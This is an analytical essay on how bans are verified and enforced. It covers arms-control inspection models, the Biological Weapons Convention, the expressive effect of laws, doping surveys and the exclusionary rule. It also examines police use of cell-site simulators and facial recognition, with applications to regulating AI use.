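Coe and Vaynman set out the conflict between detection and secrecy as a mathematical model. One government is tempted to build a weapon in secret, and another wants to stop it. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, *G* the value of success compared with being caught and punished, and *k* the cost of trying. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first government complies if

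[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

A government that cheats successfully also loses the reward, because in the model everyone learns of a finished weapon. Suppose that *λ* is 10%, *G* is 500, *k* is 10 and *S* is 100. The temptation to cheat is then 40, and monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If spies and satellites can catch that many, the governments can agree without inspections, as real governments did in the 1920s when they limited battleships, which took years to build and could hardly be hidden.

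If states cannot check compliance from outside the country, they need inspectors, whose reports may also show the other side where to attack. Above some level of openness, the inspecting government would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. In the example, an agreement requires inspectors to catch at least a third of attempts. No agreement is possible if inspections reach that level of openness when they catch only 25%. If a better inspection method lets inspectors catch 50% before reaching it, any detection rate between a third and a half will work.

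In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify the elimination of intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty signed in 1987 relied on more limited visits. For a missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

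Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of a violation when the inspection would also expose other secrets, such as how a leader is protected.

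The model optimistically assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm about a government that has complied. False alarms were a problem for seismologists in 1963, because most of the tremors they found suspicious were earthquakes.

The conflict should be milder within a country, because a regulator does not usually want to destroy the firms it inspects. But inspectors who look for one forbidden use of a computer may see everything else on it, so firms may still fear for their trade secrets and customers for their privacy.

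### Who decides what is adequate

A government that knows exactly what monitoring can detect must still decide how much undetected cheating to accept. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Daley (2026) takes up this argument in *Proving the Negative* and describes the figures of three and seven inspections as two such judgements, since no instrument had produced either number.

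The American record supports this view. An earlier US briefing paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had rejected any inspection quota based on "a purely political decision". Yet the United States lowered the number of inspections it asked for from 20 a year to between eight and ten, and then to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Better seismology explains part of the drop. By 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, but by then the Soviet offer no longer stood.

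American officials also drew opposite conclusions from the same limits on detection. The agency argued in 1965 that any tests the United States missed would be small and unlikely to affect the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought that secret tests could change the balance in the Soviet Union's favour. They added that inspections would hardly help, because nobody would request one for an undetected test.

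Opponents of a ban can exploit uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity. Daley notes that this was a real possibility, but that how much it mattered depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Critics of the test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be.

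Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. In their view, domestic critics are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections that would reassure them would reveal too much. Khrushchev's memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, partly support this view. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But the fear of revealing too much explains why Moscow wanted few inspections better than it explains why Washington kept changing its minimum.

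### A total ban without inspectors

Governments have occasionally banned something knowing they couldn't verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or possess biological weapons, but has no permanent system of inspection. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have needed wide access to laboratories and factories, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme because it saw little military value in such weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that American officials therefore expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat.

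After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Proof came only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had violated the treaty. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq also hid most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

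Vaynman and Volpe think no treaty might have been better than one with such serious compliance problems. Governments that trusted it could have neglected their defences, while the country that broke it gained an advantage. Later talks on adding inspections failed, partly because biotechnology is hard to inspect and partly, as Daley notes, because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

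Defenders of the convention can reply that because of it, the Soviet government lied about Sverdlovsk instead of claiming a right to biological weapons. Once Pasechnik had defected, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had made, which would have been harder if the programme had been legal. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons.

That is some evidence of a norm, but the treaty may not have created it. The 1925 protocol had already condemned the use of these weapons, and the United States gave up its own before the convention existed. Some other countries abandoned their programmes because they saw almost no military use for them, which may explain part of the restraint.

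## Whether an unenforced ban changes behaviour through norms

Countries that gave up biological weapons may have done so because of the treaty, or because they never much wanted the weapons. The same doubt arises whenever people obey a law that nobody enforces. Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for a change in behaviour that comes from what a law says is right or normal, not from its penalties. A popular example is a law in Berkeley, California, that required people to clean up after their dogs. The police hardly enforced it, but many owners apparently complied. The economist Patricia Funk objects that nobody tracked how dirty the streets were before the law, or compared them with the streets of San Francisco, where owners might have changed their habits without a law.

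### How a law could matter without a penalty

People can learn from a law what others disapprove of. If a legislature bans a practice, most voters probably dislike it, so someone who cares about their reputation may stop. *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025) traces this idea to the legal scholar Richard McAdams. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) gives an economic version, in which people gain honour by behaving well and suffer stigma for behaving badly. A harsh penalty can also discourage people if it suggests that few others are willing to behave well, and the government may then do better with a mild one.

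McAdams also argues that a law can coordinate expectations. Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because they expect everyone else to. Similarly, a company that uses a banned tool only because it fears its rivals are using it may stop if the ban convinces it that they have stopped. The ban won't have this effect on a company that would want the tool whatever its rivals did.

Other scholars, including Cass Sunstein, argue that a law can change what people think is right. Robert Cooter emphasises a more general sense of duty to obey the law, which leads people to comply even if they had no objection to the conduct before.

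Finally, a law gives people grounds to refuse or report. An engineer whose manager asks for a forbidden tool can reply that it is illegal, which is easier than defending a personal moral objection. If the manager insists, the engineer can report the request to an authority.

A sense of right and wrong, like the guilt in the earlier example, can restrain people even when they act in secret, but the other effects depend on colleagues, rivals or neighbours. Reporting works by raising *p*, the chance of detection, so a ban that relies on it is enforced to some extent.

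### Why people stop reporting violations

Authorities often depend on informers. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites a 2014 survey of workplace fraud, which found that tips had exposed 42.2% of cases and law enforcement agencies only 2.2%. The paper presents a mathematical model of when people will provide such tips.

In the model, each person chooses a level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then works with a randomly chosen partner. People have their own preferred levels but also want to match their partner's, since it is awkward to do business with someone whose accounts don't match yours. Anyone the authority catches above the legal maximum pays a fine and has to come down to it. People who obey the law will report a partner who doesn't, because this reduces both the harm and the mismatch, but lawbreakers keep quiet because an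 investigation would probably expose them too.

If the authority notices a share *e* of violations by itself, and a share *s* of people obey the law, the chance of being caught is

*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*

The user in the earlier example gains 100 from a violation and risks a penalty of 1,000. If the authority notices 2% of violations and 90% of people obey, *p* is about 90%, the expected penalty is about 900, and the user complies. If only 5% obey, *p* is about 7%, the expected penalty is about 70, and the user violates the ban. The same law, with the same fine and inspectors, can therefore lead to general obedience or widespread violation, depending on what people expect of one another.

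The model assumes that partners see every use. If they noticed only one in ten, *p* would be about 11% when 90% of people obeyed, which is barely enough, and about 7% when half did. If the user worked alone, *p* would stay at 2% however many other people obeyed.

A stricter law can make matters worse, because more people find it too burdensome to obey, and those who break it don't report others. Suppose most people's behaviour is at 60 on a scale of 100, and the government suddenly lowers the legal maximum to 10. Older people who are still at 60 won't report a younger partner at 60, because the authority would force the partner down to 10 and leave the two badly mismatched. Younger people expect this and ignore the law. If the government instead lowers the maximum gradually, to 55, then 50, each step requires only a small change, and people would rather comply than risk a fine. Acemoglu and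 Jackson prove that gradual tightening can achieve full compliance with a limit that would have been widely violated if imposed at once.

Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for societies with weak public enforcement and a strong wish to match other people's behaviour. A stricter law can also have the opposite effect when a partner's behaviour does enough direct harm, because people will then obey the law so that they remain free to report the partner. Governments have also sometimes overturned strong norms quickly. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of civil rights legislation in the American South, but the federal government enforced those laws.

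Reporting also depends on whether people who break the law deal with people who follow it. Smugglers mostly do business with other smugglers, whereas a firm that evades tax often has honest customers and suppliers. A company that uses a forbidden AI capability in a team with some law-abiding staff is more like the tax evader, and friends who share a downloaded AI model are more like the smugglers. The model of reporting also leaves out retaliation against informers, which may deter even a law-abiding engineer from reporting an employer.

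### Voting laws with little or no penalty

Some of the best evidence on unenforced laws comes from compulsory voting. Five of Switzerland's 26 cantons used to fine people who didn't vote, usually one franc, which was less than a dollar. Four of them abolished compulsory voting at different times. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) compared turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. After allowing for lasting differences between cantons and the national decline in turnout, Funk estimated that abolition reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points. The loss of the fine probably doesn't explain this drop. Postal voting saved people far more trouble than a franc was worth, yet it had no clear effect on turnout.

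The average depends heavily on one canton. In Aargau, where turnout had been about 80%, it fell by 16 to 18 percentage points after the duty to vote was abolished. In Zurich, where turnout was already low, abolition had no significant effect. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before the duty ended, so the decline may have led to the repeal. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, only Aargau still showed a clear effect.

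The Indian state of Karnataka made voting in local elections compulsory in 2015 but set no penalty, and turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 points, according to WUGA's *UGA study finds toothless voting laws boost turnout without penalties* (2025). Shane Singh, who led that research, also worked on a comparison of countries, which found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 8 to 10 points without sanctions and by nearly 20 with them, according to the University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting*. The size of the penalty made no visible difference, but turnout began to fall when countries stopped enforcing the law.

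These results are good evidence that a law can work with almost no penalty, but much weaker evidence that it can work without observers. Polling officials record who has voted, and neighbours may notice who has stayed at home. The Swiss authorities billed non-voters, often once a year, which reminded them of the duty. Funk notes that the people who collected the fines knew exactly who hadn't voted. In the deterrence condition, *F* was close to zero but *p* was high, whereas someone who secretly uses a forbidden program is unlikely to be caught, even if the penalty is large.

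### Experiments on obligations and norms

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an obligation from the effect of its penalty more cleanly. In a public-goods game, players decide how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. If four players share a pot that the experimenter doubles, someone who puts in 10 gets only 5 of it back. Each player therefore earns the most by keeping their own money and sharing what the others put in.

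In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2006) varied the minimum contribution that players were told to make, while leaving their incentives unchanged. Higher minimums led to higher contributions, but contributions still declined over time, and an unexpected increase in the minimum raised them only temporarily. In a later experiment, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found that an obligation affected both what players expected others to do and how willing they were to cooperate. So the obligation a ban creates may increase compliance at first, but people need some other reason to keep complying.

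Hermstrüwer and Khesali studied theft with no punishment. The winner of a contest could take money from the loser, and on average took slightly more than half. Winners took less when players first voted on whether taking the money was acceptable and then learned the result. When the result stayed secret, the vote had no significant effect. The change seems to have come from learning what other people thought, rather than from having to think about the question oneself.

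It is harder to show that real laws change norms, because legislatures often ban things people already dislike. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by asking about acts just either side of a legal limit, such as a shopkeeper selling alcohol to someone one month over 18 or one month under. The harm is nearly identical, so a sudden change in people's judgement at the limit probably comes from the law. In the main experiment, 1,248 people in Britain could earn money by correctly guessing how others would judge each act.

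On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), the rating for the alcohol sale fell by 0.86 to 1.10 at the legal limit, depending on the sample and method. The rating for driving fell less, by 0.27 to 0.78, when the speed was 71 miles per hour instead of 69. When the researchers invented other limits that campaigners or friends in the story supported, seven of ten tests showed no significant drop. A 2023 version of the study, with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, also concluded that laws can change norms.

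Detection may matter even when a ban works through norms. Lane and colleagues argue that breaking a law damages a person's reputation partly because it shows the person was willing to risk a penalty and a criminal record. If the risk is smaller, observers can infer less about the offender's character. In their experiment, the law's effect on what people thought others would approve of was generally weaker among participants who thought that a violation was hard to measure or might be accidental, as with speeding. There was less evidence that police tolerance weakens the effect. The experiment also didn't measure what people would do in private.

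### When a small fine backfires

Adding a small penalty to a norm can make people less likely to follow it. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay on when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. According to Today in Econ (2007), the study covered ten centres in Haifa, and the fine was 10 shekels for a parent more than ten minutes late. More parents came late after the fine was introduced. Their explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, but began to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare.

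The fine raised *pF* but lowered *N*. If guilt had deterred a parent as much as a fine of 45, and a fine of 10 reduced that to 15, the total deterrent would have fallen from 45 to 25. Funk suspects that something similar happened in Zurich, which raised its fine for not voting from one franc to ten, though other explanations fit a single canton just as well. A large enough fine would presumably still work where violations are easy to see. When the use is secret, a lawmaker who describes the fine as the cost of breaking the rules may weaken the guilt that was the only thing stopping people.

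### Doping in elite sport

Elite sport has a strong norm against doping, but tests detect it poorly and the rewards are large. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011. It estimates that about 44% of athletes at the World Championships in South Korea and 57% at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the biological tests at these events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study many doping cases remain undiscovered in professional sport*.

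Few athletes would admit to doping if anyone could use the answer against them. In a randomised-response survey, chance decides whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether a relative's birthday falls in the first half of the year. Only the athlete knows which question it was, so a "yes" doesn't show that the athlete doped, but researchers can still estimate the rate for the whole group. Suppose a third of athletes get the harmless question and half of them answer "yes". Those answers make up about 17% of all answers. If 46% of all answers are "yes", the other 29 percentage points come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44% of them have doped.

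The main objection is that busy athletes may not follow such odd instructions. With the odds in this example, random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If the true rate were 14%, about five in six athletes would have to answer at random to produce an estimate of 44%, which is hard to believe. But the estimate would also reach 44% if only about 27% of athletes pressed "yes" without reading the question. Errors that lower the estimate are also likely, since some athletes who had doped may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

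The survey results also don't mean that the tests missed nearly every violator who took one, because the survey covered a whole year and an athlete who had stopped doping months earlier could honestly pass a test at the competition. But other evidence points to a large gap between doping and detection. Athletes give several hundred thousand samples each year, and 1–2% test positive, while the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's biological measurements over time, suggests a doping rate of about 14%, according to Ulrich and colleagues.

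Athletes may believe that doping is wrong but also believe that their rivals do it. A ban expresses disapproval, but it can't reassure honest athletes about rivals whom the tests can't catch. Nobody knows how many athletes would dope if it were legal, so the norm may still restrain many of them, though it clearly doesn't restrain enough to make up for weak tests. Licensing might not do much better, because elite athletes are already treated much like licensees. The authorities know who they are, test them regularly and can end their careers.

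### Where a norm is most likely to help

A norm is most likely to change behaviour when people gain little by breaking it. Someone who doesn't vote saves an hour or so, and even a weak sense of duty can outweigh that. The gain from cheating to win an Olympic medal or stealing a competitor's secrets may far outweigh the guilt most people would feel.

An unenforced law is also more likely to change behaviour if the people who might break it work alongside others who would notice and object. Hermstrüwer and Khesali cite research in which engineers in Silicon Valley said that they obeyed trade-secret laws on moral grounds, but this moral effect did not extend to digital file sharing. One difference, though not the only one, is that engineers have colleagues and a professional reputation at stake, unlike people copying films at home. This fits the view of Nadler (2017) that laws influence people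 largely through the values of the groups they belong to. Bans on AI in peer review and in schools also apply to groups with shared standards, though much of the use happens in private.

Prior agreement with a law also matters, but it needn't be complete. In a survey experiment with 2,913 participants, *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) found that law influenced perceived norms most when the right course was unclear. This can be reconciled with Aargau, where the duty to vote mattered most in a canton that already had high turnout, because people who are unsure can still accept a law's guidance, whereas people who firmly disagree may ignore it. New uses of AI are often unfamiliar enough that many people are unsure about them, so banning a use early might influence people more than banning it once it is routine.

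Lawmakers who want people to report colleagues for dangerous uses of AI should be careful about banning harmless ones. Acemoglu and Jackson argue that strict laws against minor drug offences can make laws against gangs ineffective, because so many residents are offenders themselves and avoid the police. A ban on all private use of a capable open-weight model could similarly deter its users from reporting someone they knew was using one to plan an attack. Banning only the dangerous use would leave them free to report it.

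## Excluding evidence: phone trackers, facial recognition and hacked messages

Police gain less from a secret search if courts refuse to admit evidence obtained by a forbidden method. American lawyers call this the exclusionary rule. It has applied in US federal courts since 1914 and in state courts since the Supreme Court decided *Mapp v. Ohio* in 1961.

One argument for the rule is that courts shouldn't take part in illegal conduct by using its proceeds. But Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, doubted that this argument ever decided cases. By the 1960s the Supreme Court was calling deterrence the rule's "single and distinct" purpose.

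### How exclusion removes the gain

Suppose detectives search a flat illegally and find a gun. Prosecutors charge the tenant, whose lawyer learns how the police got the gun and asks the judge to suppress it, which means keeping it out of the trial. If the judge agrees, the prosecutors may have to drop the charge. Nobody fines the detectives, but their work is wasted. Suppression generally covers later discoveries too, so if a notebook in the flat led the detectives to a stash of drugs, the judge may also exclude the drugs.

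The user in the earlier example gained 100 from a forbidden act, 40 of which came from open display. If courts always excluded the evidence, the user would lose that 40. But exclusion requires the case to reach court, the defence to learn of the method, and the judge to be willing to suppress the evidence. If the defence contests one case in ten, learns of the method in half of those, and wins half of the arguments that follow, courts exclude the evidence from only one illegal search in 40, and the user's expected loss is 1.

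That figure is a little too pessimistic, because a defendant who knows about an illegal search can use it to bargain for a lighter sentence without a hearing. So disclosure matters even in cases that never go to trial.

### Where exclusion fails

About 95% of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and defendants who plead guilty normally give up the right to challenge a search. Many plead guilty before their lawyers have seen all the evidence.

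Judges also admit much illegally obtained evidence. In 1984, the Supreme Court created a good-faith exception for officers who reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be invalid (Pizzi, 2013). This exception especially helps police who use a new technology, because no court may yet have told them that the usual paperwork is inadequate. The Supreme Court has also refused to exclude such evidence from grand jury proceedings, which decide whether to bring serious charges, and from some civil cases. Defendants can usually object only to a violation of their own rights, so police who illegally search one person's phone may be able to use the messages against somebody else.

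Exclusion has even less effect on people who never intended to use what they find in court. Oaks thought it probably couldn't deter the large share of police work that isn't meant to produce evidence for a prosecution. An intelligence agency may want only to know where someone is. When its information does reach prosecutors, the defence may not hear of it. Congress authorised a large programme of surveillance without individual warrants in 2008, and the law required prosecutors to tell defendants if they used evidence from it. The Justice Department didn't give its first such notice until October 2013.

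Police can also hide the forbidden method by rebuilding the case from a source they can disclose, a practice known as parallel construction. Suppose an agency learns from a secret phone intercept that a lorry is carrying drugs. The agency tells local police where to find it, and they follow it until the driver breaks a traffic rule. They stop the lorry, bring a sniffer dog and find the drugs. Their report begins with the traffic offence, so the judge sees a lawful stop and the defence has no reason to ask about an intercept.

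The US Drug Enforcement Administration's Special Operations Division is one of several bodies that help to conceal where cases began, according to The Intercept (2018). Human Rights Watch's *US secret evidence erodes fair trial rights* (2018) concluded that the authorities may be doing this regularly. Nobody can say how often, because when this practice, known as parallel construction, succeeds, the case appears to have begun with an ordinary event such as a traffic stop.

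### The wiretap statute

American law on phone tapping deals with some of these problems through a 1968 federal statute that requires police to get a judge's order before listening to a call. The people named in the order must normally receive notice within 90 days after the tapping ends, and prosecutors who want to use a recording must give the defendant the order and the application at least ten days beforehand. The order is in effect a licence, and it creates a record that a defence lawyer can examine.

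The wiretap law has its own suppression rule, which is wider than the constitutional one in some respects. It covers grand juries, government agencies and legislative committees as well as trials. But when Congress extended the law to email and other electronic communications in 1986, it left them out of the suppression rule. If the police intercept a defendant's emails in breach of the law, the defendant can have them excluded only by showing that the interception also violated the Constitution, and must then overcome the good-faith exception. Otherwise the remedy is to sue for damages.

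Congress also created a much weaker procedure in 1986 for devices that record the numbers a phone dials. Police can get an order for one by certifying that the information is relevant to an investigation, and the law has no rule excluding evidence obtained in violation of it. Police later used these orders for cell-site simulators, which are much more powerful.

### What the studies found

Oaks tried to test whether exclusion deters the police and found very little good evidence. In a 1963 survey by Stuart Nagel, 113 police chiefs, judges, lawyers and civil libertarians described how searches had changed since 1960. In the states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the rule, 75% reported that the police obeyed search law more closely, but so did 57% in states that already had it. Respondents in the newly covered states were also much more likely to say that searches had become less effective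 (43% against 9%). These were opinions, and more than half of the people Nagel asked didn't reply.

Oaks got a more direct measure from Chicago court records. Illinois had used the rule for decades, so police who took it seriously should have lost few cases. On 12 sample days in 1969, judges threw out the evidence against 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of people charged with carrying concealed weapons. The gambling figure had been 76% in 1950. One explanation is that the police cared more about harassing gamblers than convicting them, so losing in court mattered little to them.

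The Chicago figures show that many illegal searches took place despite the rule, but they can't show how many it prevented. In Washington, judges suppressed evidence in only about 4% of narcotics felonies and 1% of weapons felonies. Oaks attributed the contrast to differences between the two cities' justice systems, and concluded that the data gave little support to the claim that the rule deterred illegal searches but didn't disprove it. Oaks nevertheless wanted to abolish the rule for searches and let victims sue the officers or their employers.

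There is other evidence that police did respond to *Mapp*. According to the encyclopedia article *Exclusionary Rule*, warrants in major cities that had not had the rule before rose from a handful to hundreds a year, and police began to train officers in search law. These are changes in paperwork and training, but there was probably some change in searches too.

In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, Atkins and Rubin (2003) compared crime in states that already had an exclusionary rule in 1961 with crime in states that did not, allowing for differences such as demographics. There were 24 states in each group, as Rubin explains in a passage quoted in Prairie Pundit's *The high cost of the exclusionary rule* (2009). Atkins and Rubin estimated that imposing the rule on states without it raised larceny by 3.9%, car theft by 4.4%, burglary by 6.3%, robbery by 7.7% and assault by 18%.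 The main impact was on smaller cities, according to Rubin's summary of the same title.

If those estimates are right, the rule must have changed what the police did, since a rule they ignored couldn't have raised crime. Opponents of exclusion therefore can't easily cite both this study and the Chicago figures. They could argue that the rule hampers lawful policing without stopping illegal searches, but they would need separate evidence for that.

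Oaks gives a reason to doubt the size of the effect. Requests to suppress evidence were heavily concentrated in narcotics, weapons and gambling cases, and Oaks warned against judging the rule by overall crime rates. Assault cases rarely involved such a request, yet assault shows the largest increase. Police who searched fewer people may have found fewer weapons, which could have led to more assaults. But crime was also rising nationally in the 1960s, and the states that had rejected the rule may have differed from the others in ways the statistical controls missed. The study is some evidence that the rule increased crime, though I would not rely on the 18% figure.

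### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identities. Police can find a particular phone, even inside a home, by measuring its signal. The device also collects identifying data from other phones in the area, and their owners have no practical way to notice.

The FBI let local police have phone trackers only if they signed non-disclosure agreements. Under the agreement that Baltimore's police signed in 2011, the FBI could ask prosecutors to drop a case rather than reveal how the device worked. The FBI said that criminals would otherwise learn to evade it. The agreement also kept defence lawyers from learning about searches they might have challenged.

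Some prosecutors gave up evidence or charges to keep the simulators secret. In Tallahassee, Florida, a judge ordered the state to show the device to the lawyers of a man accused of armed robbery. Prosecutors then offered him six months' probation, when he had been facing at least four years in prison. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped charges against three robbery suspects in 2015, shortly before an officer was due to answer questions about a simulator. In a Baltimore robbery case in 2014, a detective refused to answer questions, citing the non-disclosure agreement. After the judge threatened to hold the detective in contempt, prosecutors withdrew the phone and gun that police had found from evidence.

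These cases show that disclosure could hurt the prosecution, but it was too rare to stop the police from using simulators. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the department had used them about 4,300 times since 2007.

Baltimore police used a cell-site simulator in 2014 to find Kerron Andrews, whom they suspected of attempted murder. They had only a court order meant for recording dialled numbers, and their application didn't mention a simulator. They traced Andrews's phone to a house and found a gun there. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court upheld the suppression of the gun. It held that police needed a warrant, and refused to apply the good-faith exception because they had obtained the order with a misleading application. A year later Maryland's highest court allowed evidence from a simulator in a murder case because it found that the detectives had reasonably relied on their court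 order. So even in the same city, suppression could depend on what the police had told the judge.

Andrews also sued for damages. In 2020 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the record didn't show basic facts about the device, such as its range and how many innocent people's phones it might affect. By then Andrews had known about the search for years and had lawyers working on it.

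The publicity did change official policy. In September 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get a warrant in most cases. Suppression probably contributed, but so did the reporters and civil liberties groups who had obtained the agreements.

### City bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of possible matches. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019 and other cities followed, but police elsewhere could still use it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, two Miami detectives ran the FBI's photographs of rioters through a commercial program, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

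Police in cities with bans could therefore ask other forces to search for them. MacMillan (2024), reporting for the Washington Post, found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly done so. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Five is a small number for a large city, so the ban may have reduced use considerably, though the count includes only requests that came to light.

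Courts don't automatically exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking a city ban. The constitutional exclusionary rule covers only violations of the Constitution, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to extend it to an arrest that broke only state law. A ban on a police tool therefore needs its own rule for excluding evidence, and a city may lack the power to impose one on state courts.

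Defendants also have to know that the police used the software. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants. In some police reports, officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A defendant who suspects that police ran a facial recognition search may need evidence of it before a court will help them find out. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, notes that courts have refused such requests as "too speculative".

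### Live cameras in New Orleans

A 2022 ordinance allowed New Orleans police limited use of facial recognition and required them to report to the city council. From early 2023 they also received alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit network with more than 200 cameras that could recognise faces. When a camera detected a possible match with a watchlist, an app immediately notified officers on their phones. EU law now bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places.

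At least 34 arrests followed these alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*, and none of them appeared in the police department's quarterly reports to the council. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says the alerts broke the ordinance, which forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool". It also says the people arrested were not told the technology had been used, so they would have had little chance to ask a judge to suppress the matches.

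Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reported that the police paused the alerts in April 2025 after questions from the Washington Post. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, still considered live facial recognition valuable, but told Michigan Public (2025) that the alerts would not resume until the department was "clearly within the law". A proposal to legalise them failed to pass that year. Once the practice became public, the ordinance gave the chief a reason to stop, but for about two years it had relied for reporting on the same police department that was breaking the rules.

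### Facial recognition in court

In February 2024, Cleveland detectives investigating a murder sent pictures from a shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre. The centre used Clearview AI, a program that searches photographs collected from the internet, and told the detectives that Qeyeon Tolbert was a likely match. The centre warned in its report that the results were only leads and should not be used in court filings. A detective applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. The application said that the centre had provided "an identification" and didn't mention facial recognition. Police searched the flat and found a gun.

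The trial judge suppressed the evidence in January 2025. Prosecutors said this ended any reasonable chance of convicting Tolbert, according to The Record. An appeals court reversed the decision in September. Writing for the court in *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) explained that the trial judge had not addressed whether the detective made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application would have justified the search without it.

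A court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), civil liberties and defence groups argued that without the supposed identification, the application linked the suspect only to a building with several flats. Prosecutors replied that the suspect had used a door that led only to Tolbert's flat, but the application did not include that detail.

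The Tolbert dispute is about what the detective told a judge, and Ohio had not banned the software. The case progressed as it did because prosecutors eventually told the defence about the match. The same brief includes a 2024 order in which a Minnesota judge excluded a facial recognition match because the method was unreliable. The prosecution went ahead because someone had independently named the defendant in a tip. Exclusion therefore does little to hinder the police when they have another source, whether they found it honestly or constructed it afterwards.

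In New York, police rules limited facial recognition searches to arrest and parole photographs. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that a detective got around this limit with help from the fire department, which had Clearview's facial recognition software. The detective identified a student, Zuhdi Ahmed, from pictures that included a school play. Ahmed's lawyers argued that prosecutors had failed to hand over evidence about the search, and the court dismissed the case, according to Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*.

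New Jersey has gone furthest on disclosure. In June 2026 its Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must reveal any use of facial recognition in a criminal investigation and how it contributed to the case, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). The ruling doesn't require judges to suppress evidence, but raising the chance of disclosure from a half to nearly one would almost double the expected loss from a forbidden search in the earlier calculation. The ruling wouldn't help with searches that police hide even from prosecutors.

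### The EncroChat hack

EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were criminals. In spring 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, used the company's server to install software that copied messages from users' phones. They shared the data with other countries. By June 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. France kept the details of the hack secret on national security grounds.

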